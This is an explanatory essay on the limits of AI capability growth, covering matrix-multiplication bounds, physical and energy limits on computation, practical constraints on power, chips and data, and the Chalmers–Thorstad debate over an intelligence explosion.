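A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. For centuries people thought no method could be faster, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes at least eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. Applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, his method lowers the exponent from 3 to about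 2.81.

| Date | Lowest exponent reached |
|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 |
| 1969 | 2.81 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 |
| 2026, before October | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers. Alman and Li (2026) described 2 as the only known lower bound and said researchers had often conjectured that the exponent is exactly 2.

Li (2026) points out in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that the record upper bound on the exponent had improved only in the third decimal place since 1990. At that pace, lowering it from 2.371 to 2.25 would have taken about a thousand years, but OpenAI's model did it in one release. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) then showed in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the ingredients of the model's proof could not give a bound below 2.25. This limit applied only to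 that method, so a different one might still have reached 2.

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4, and the proof checker Lean has verified the exponent. Someone extrapolating from the record in early 2026 would have expected it to stay near 2.37, while the experts expected 2. Both were wrong, and the long stall near 2.37 was unrelated to the true limit.

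For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, and ignoring constant factors, the exponents give these totals:

| Exponent | Operations for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 (textbook method) | 1 trillion |
| 2.371177 (previous record) | 3.1 billion |
| 2.25 (proven limit) | 1 billion |
| 2 (the usual conjecture) | 100 million |

The previous record therefore left room for about a threefold saving, compared with thirtyfold if the exponent had been 2. But constant factors matter a great deal in practice, and *What the Machine Invented*, a 2026 survey of OpenAI's mathematics, notes that the October argument gives no matrix size at which the new method would be competitive. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since supplied an explicit algorithm, but it will not suddenly make chatbots faster.

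OpenAI's paper also derives a minimum number of operations for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, though OpenAI has not yet formalised this result in Lean. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, gives the minimum as half of n^(9/4), rounded up, counting only multiplications and divisions that depend on the inputs. When n is 10,000, that is 500 million, so no exact algorithm can beat the textbook method's trillion multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000. The limit is loose for small matrices. For four-by-four matrices it is 12, while the best known method for complex numbers uses 48 multiplications.

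All of this applies to exact multiplication. Neural networks tolerate rounding and approximation, and a developer could also design a network that multiplies fewer matrices. The theorem therefore limits one step in today's AI systems, and we can't derive a maximum level of ability from it.

### Why proven limits are rare

Proving an upper bound on the work a problem takes requires only one good algorithm, but a lower bound has to hold for every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. OpenAI's proof establishes a lower bound indirectly, starting with circuits that check whether a list contains any repeats. If the matrix exponent were below 9/4, many such circuits could be compressed into one that is smaller than the minimum size the paper proves for that task.

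That bound on list-checking grows faster than the list. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that researchers had looked for such a bound for decades. Ryan Williams of MIT called the subject essentially a black hole for research since the early 1970s. So a forecaster may find no proven ceiling on some ability just because nobody knows how to prove one.

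Limits that people assume without proof are less reliable. One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) illustrates with the problem of setting 100 on/off switches to satisfy a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. Trying every setting means checking about 10^30 of them, and the hypothesis held that the work must grow exponentially with the number of switches. AI systems disproved it in 2026 by finding slightly faster algorithms. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published limits depended on it. They also show that a slightly weaker, still plausible hypothesis can replace it in many of those results, so most of the old limits may need only a small correction.

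### A limit on quantum computers

Some forecasters hope that quantum computers will suddenly increase computing power. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors large numbers exponentially faster than any known ordinary method, but it works by finding the period of a repeating sequence, and very few sequences repeat. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that, for yes-or-no questions, quantum computers can get by with reading exponentially less of the input only when the input is special in this kind of way. The conjecture dates to a 2008 lecture by Aaronson, and David Turturean proved it in 2026 using a non-public Anthropic model and a research system built at the startup Physical Superintelligence.

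*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains how the limit follows. If a quantum algorithm reads its input t times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2t in the input bits. The theorem guarantees that whenever this polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter. On most inputs, the number of reads needed grows as a power of t rather than exponentially.

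A power can still be large, since 100 to the seventh power is 10^14. The theorem also applies only to the number of times the input is read, not to the rest of the computation. It doesn't cover search problems, for which researchers have found exponential quantum advantages even without specially structured inputs. It is still evidence against forecasts that quantum computers will speed up everything exponentially.

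### Perfect games and unpredictable weather

Games have a best possible result. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw, so no AI can beat a perfect opponent from the opening position. Perfect play in chess probably also leads to a draw. If the best chess program drew 90% of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player's Elo rating would be only 35 points higher.

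The ceiling in chess is far above human level. The best programs have ratings of about 3,600, while the highest any person has reached is 2,882. The two rating scales don't match exactly, but a 700-point gap means the person would score less than 2% of the available points in a match. In noughts and crosses, any careful adult plays perfectly. How close people come to the best possible play varies from game to game, so a ceiling in one task is poor evidence about the ceiling in another.

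Weather forecasts have a different limit, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors double every day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by about five days (log₂ 10 × 1.5). Another tenfold improvement adds at most five more, and probably less, because errors at small scales grow faster. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks, only a few days beyond today's best forecasts. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the measurements but could not recover information that nobody measured.

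*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay by a computational neuroscientist, extends this to human affairs, arguing that an AI a thousand times smarter than people still couldn't predict an opponent far ahead, so its power would soon level off. The premise is reasonable for many chaotic systems, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. A chess program beats a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will choose, because it has a good reply to most of them. Engineers also handle unpredictability by building things that work in any weather. An AI that can't forecast a market or a war more than a few weeks ahead could still react faster and plan for more possibilities than its rivals.

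### Heat and the laws of physics

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

NVIDIA's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, uses about 1,000 watts to do roughly 2.25 × 10^15 calculations per second with 16-bit numbers. Each calculation therefore takes 4.4 × 10^-13 joules, about 150 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But the circuits erase many bits per calculation. If they erase a thousand, which is only a rough guess, the chip uses 150,000 times the minimum. If energy efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach the minimum in about 34 years.

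Ordinary silicon chips will probably stop improving much earlier. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the minimum energy losses from switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. Its central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023. That is fewer than eight doublings, or 15 years at the same pace. Going further would take another kind of device. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that ran every step reversibly could in principle use less energy, though nobody has built a competitive one.

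Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated a much more distant limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another:

operations per second = 2E / (π × ħ)

ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Converting one kilogram entirely to energy gives 9 × 10^16 joules, for which the formula allows about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. That is about 10^35 times the speed of the B200, or 10^32 if one 16-bit calculation counts as a thousand elementary operations. Lloyd's computer would be a ball of plasma at around a billion degrees, so nobody treats it as an engineering target.

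Exponential growth would reach even this limit fairly soon. A factor of 10^35 is 116 doublings, which would take 232 years at one doubling every two years. In 2002 Lloyd estimated that the entire observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. If training compute kept quadrupling each year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 calculations, it would pass that number in about 155 years. The current trend in compute therefore can't last two more centuries under known physics, but physics alone wouldn't stop it within any period forecasters usually consider.

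### Power, chips, data and money

Companies will reach practical limits much earlier. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that four constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in calculations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power, with several sites working together | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 40 to 4,000 times |
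| Supply of AI chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 200 to 10,000 times |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 120 to 400,000 times |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6,000 to 200,000 times |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 calculations would probably be feasible, with power as the tightest constraint. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute keeps quadrupling each year from July 2025, it will reach that level in late 2029, so the present trend could continue for about three more years before reaching these limits.

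The power used for training can keep growing after 2030, but not for long at the present rate. In a 2025 report, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If the largest run drew 10 gigawatts in 2030 and that figure doubled every year, a single run would need all of today's electricity by about 2038.

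Spending would reach a ceiling at a similar date. If the largest training run now costs $1 billion and that cost grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, it would reach $1 trillion, about 1% of the world economy, in seven and a half years. Five years later it would equal the whole world economy. Revenue from AI might justify spending 1%, but spending growth would have to slow well before the share reached 100%.

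The data limit depends on whether data produced by models counts. Epoch AI estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text. Under Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per weight, training a model on all of it once would take 2.7 × 10^28 calculations, about 50 times as many as Grok 4 took. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that this leaves little room for improvement, since each equal gain needs several times more data. That is right for predicting human text, where the irreducible loss sets a further limit. The argument is less convincing for programming and mathematics, because a model can generate attempts and a computer can check them.

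Communication delay between chips is the least familiar constraint. During training, thousands of chips process different examples or different parts of the network, then exchange results after each step. Adding chips gives each one less work per step, but the exchange still takes time. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that, with current technology, three-month runs start losing efficiency at around 10^28 calculations and become infeasible at around 10^31. Longer runs, faster connections or larger batches of examples would raise both numbers.

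These practical limits are temporary. They determine when growth in compute has to slow, unless AI itself speeds up the construction of power plants and chip factories. After that, improvement would depend much more on software.

### How much more efficient could software become?

Sorting software came close to its ceiling quickly. Bubble sort, a simple method, needs around 500 billion comparisons to put a million items in order. Quicksort, invented in 1959, needs about 25 million on average. No method that works by comparing pairs can average fewer than about 18.5 million, because each comparison has only two outcomes and there are a million factorial possible orders. After quicksort, the average number of comparisons could fall by only about a quarter.

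*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* cites sorting as a reason to expect large gains in machine learning to come first and small ones later. But gains in sorting shrank because quicksort happened to be close to the proven lower bound. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for learning, and in matrix multiplication a large gain came after 36 years of tiny ones.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that once AI can fully automate AI research, software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. That is a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion, measured in effective training compute. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, it is 6 to 16 years' worth of progress.

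The human brain offers a rough check. Joseph Carlsmith judged in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that 10^15 calculations per second are probably enough to match what the brain does. Thirty years at that rate come to about 10^24 calculations, and training Grok 4 took 500 times as many. The ratio is 50,000 with Moravec's lower figure for the brain and 50 with Kurzweil's higher one. Software that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore gain roughly two to five orders of magnitude in efficiency over Grok 4. The first AI to automate research may take more compute to train than Grok 4, which would increase that gain, but most of Davidson and Houlden's range still requires software that learns far more efficiently than people do.

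The comparison might also overstate how efficiently the brain learns. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and according to the forum essay, a child's learning may resemble fine-tuning a model that has already been trained. This makes the brain weaker evidence that efficient learning from scratch is possible. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it can't contain much ready-made knowledge. Evolution must have passed on mostly a good way of learning, and developers would need to find something similar only once.

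### The dispute between Chalmers and Thorstad

Philosophers have argued about whether AI could far exceed human intelligence. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds people by at least as much as people exceed mice. He builds on Good's argument to reason that if people can create AI+ by a method that can be extended, AI+ can extend that method further, and so on up to AI++, unless something prevents it.

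Chalmers considers whether the improvements might shrink and level off, as with the machines that score 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. He avoids this by assuming that a given percentage increase in intelligence brings at least the same percentage increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepts that physics and computation set some limit, but sees no good reason to think it is near the human level.

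In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad criticizes that assumption. Good ideas become harder to find, as the growing research effort needed to sustain Moore's law suggests. Experiments and other slow steps hold up the rest of the work. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. Thorstad concludes that supporters of an intelligence explosion haven't given enough evidence for such a strong claim about growth.

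Both could be partly right, because a high ceiling may still take a lot of compute to reach. Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more able than the last on some scale. A hundredfold gain then takes about 48 generations. If each generation needs 20% more effective compute than the one before, the last needs about 6,300 times as much as the first. If each needs twice as much, the factor is about 3 × 10^14. Returns diminish in both cases, but the first increase would fit easily within Davidson and Houlden's range for software, while the second might exhaust it.

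Thorstad's evidence is strongest against a sudden leap and weaker against a large gain over time. Chess programs passed the best human players by hundreds of rating points despite diminishing returns throughout. His argument also can't establish where progress ends, since growth that keeps slowing may still pass every level, as the linear curve does. Chalmers gives a good argument that capability above the human level is possible, but he only assumes how quickly anyone could reach it.

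### Is there any ceiling near human level?

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* is one of the few works to name a specific ceiling. It predicts that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who has all of human knowledge in memory. It argues that new knowledge comes from experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is, and that a single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth.

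One constraint is enough to set a ceiling, but only at the level where it applies, and the essay gives no reason why several unrelated constraints should all apply near the human level. The time that experiments take limits how fast knowledge grows, as does the minimum length of a research cycle, but it doesn't limit how much there is to know. Mathematics needs no experiments, and AI has just settled two open questions in it, one dating from 1969 and the other from 2008. That would be surprising if the best human mathematicians were close to the limit.

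A commenter on the essay adds that the brain has limits that computers don't share. Neurons fire up to about 100 times a second, far more slowly than a chip's circuits switch, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The comparison of speeds is crude, because billions of neurons work at once. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if limits like these had stopped evolution exactly where intelligence becomes impossible to improve.

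Even a ceiling at the level of the best human experts would allow very large change, because companies can copy software. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for 2030 is a supply of 20 million chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H100. If each chip could run one AI researcher at human speed, which is an optimistic assumption, the AI researchers would do about 88 million working years of research a year, because they could work around the clock and a human working year is about 2,000 hours. The world now has roughly 9 million full-time researchers. Research wouldn't go ten times as fast, because limits on laboratories and coordination would leave much of the extra work duplicated or waiting for experiments.
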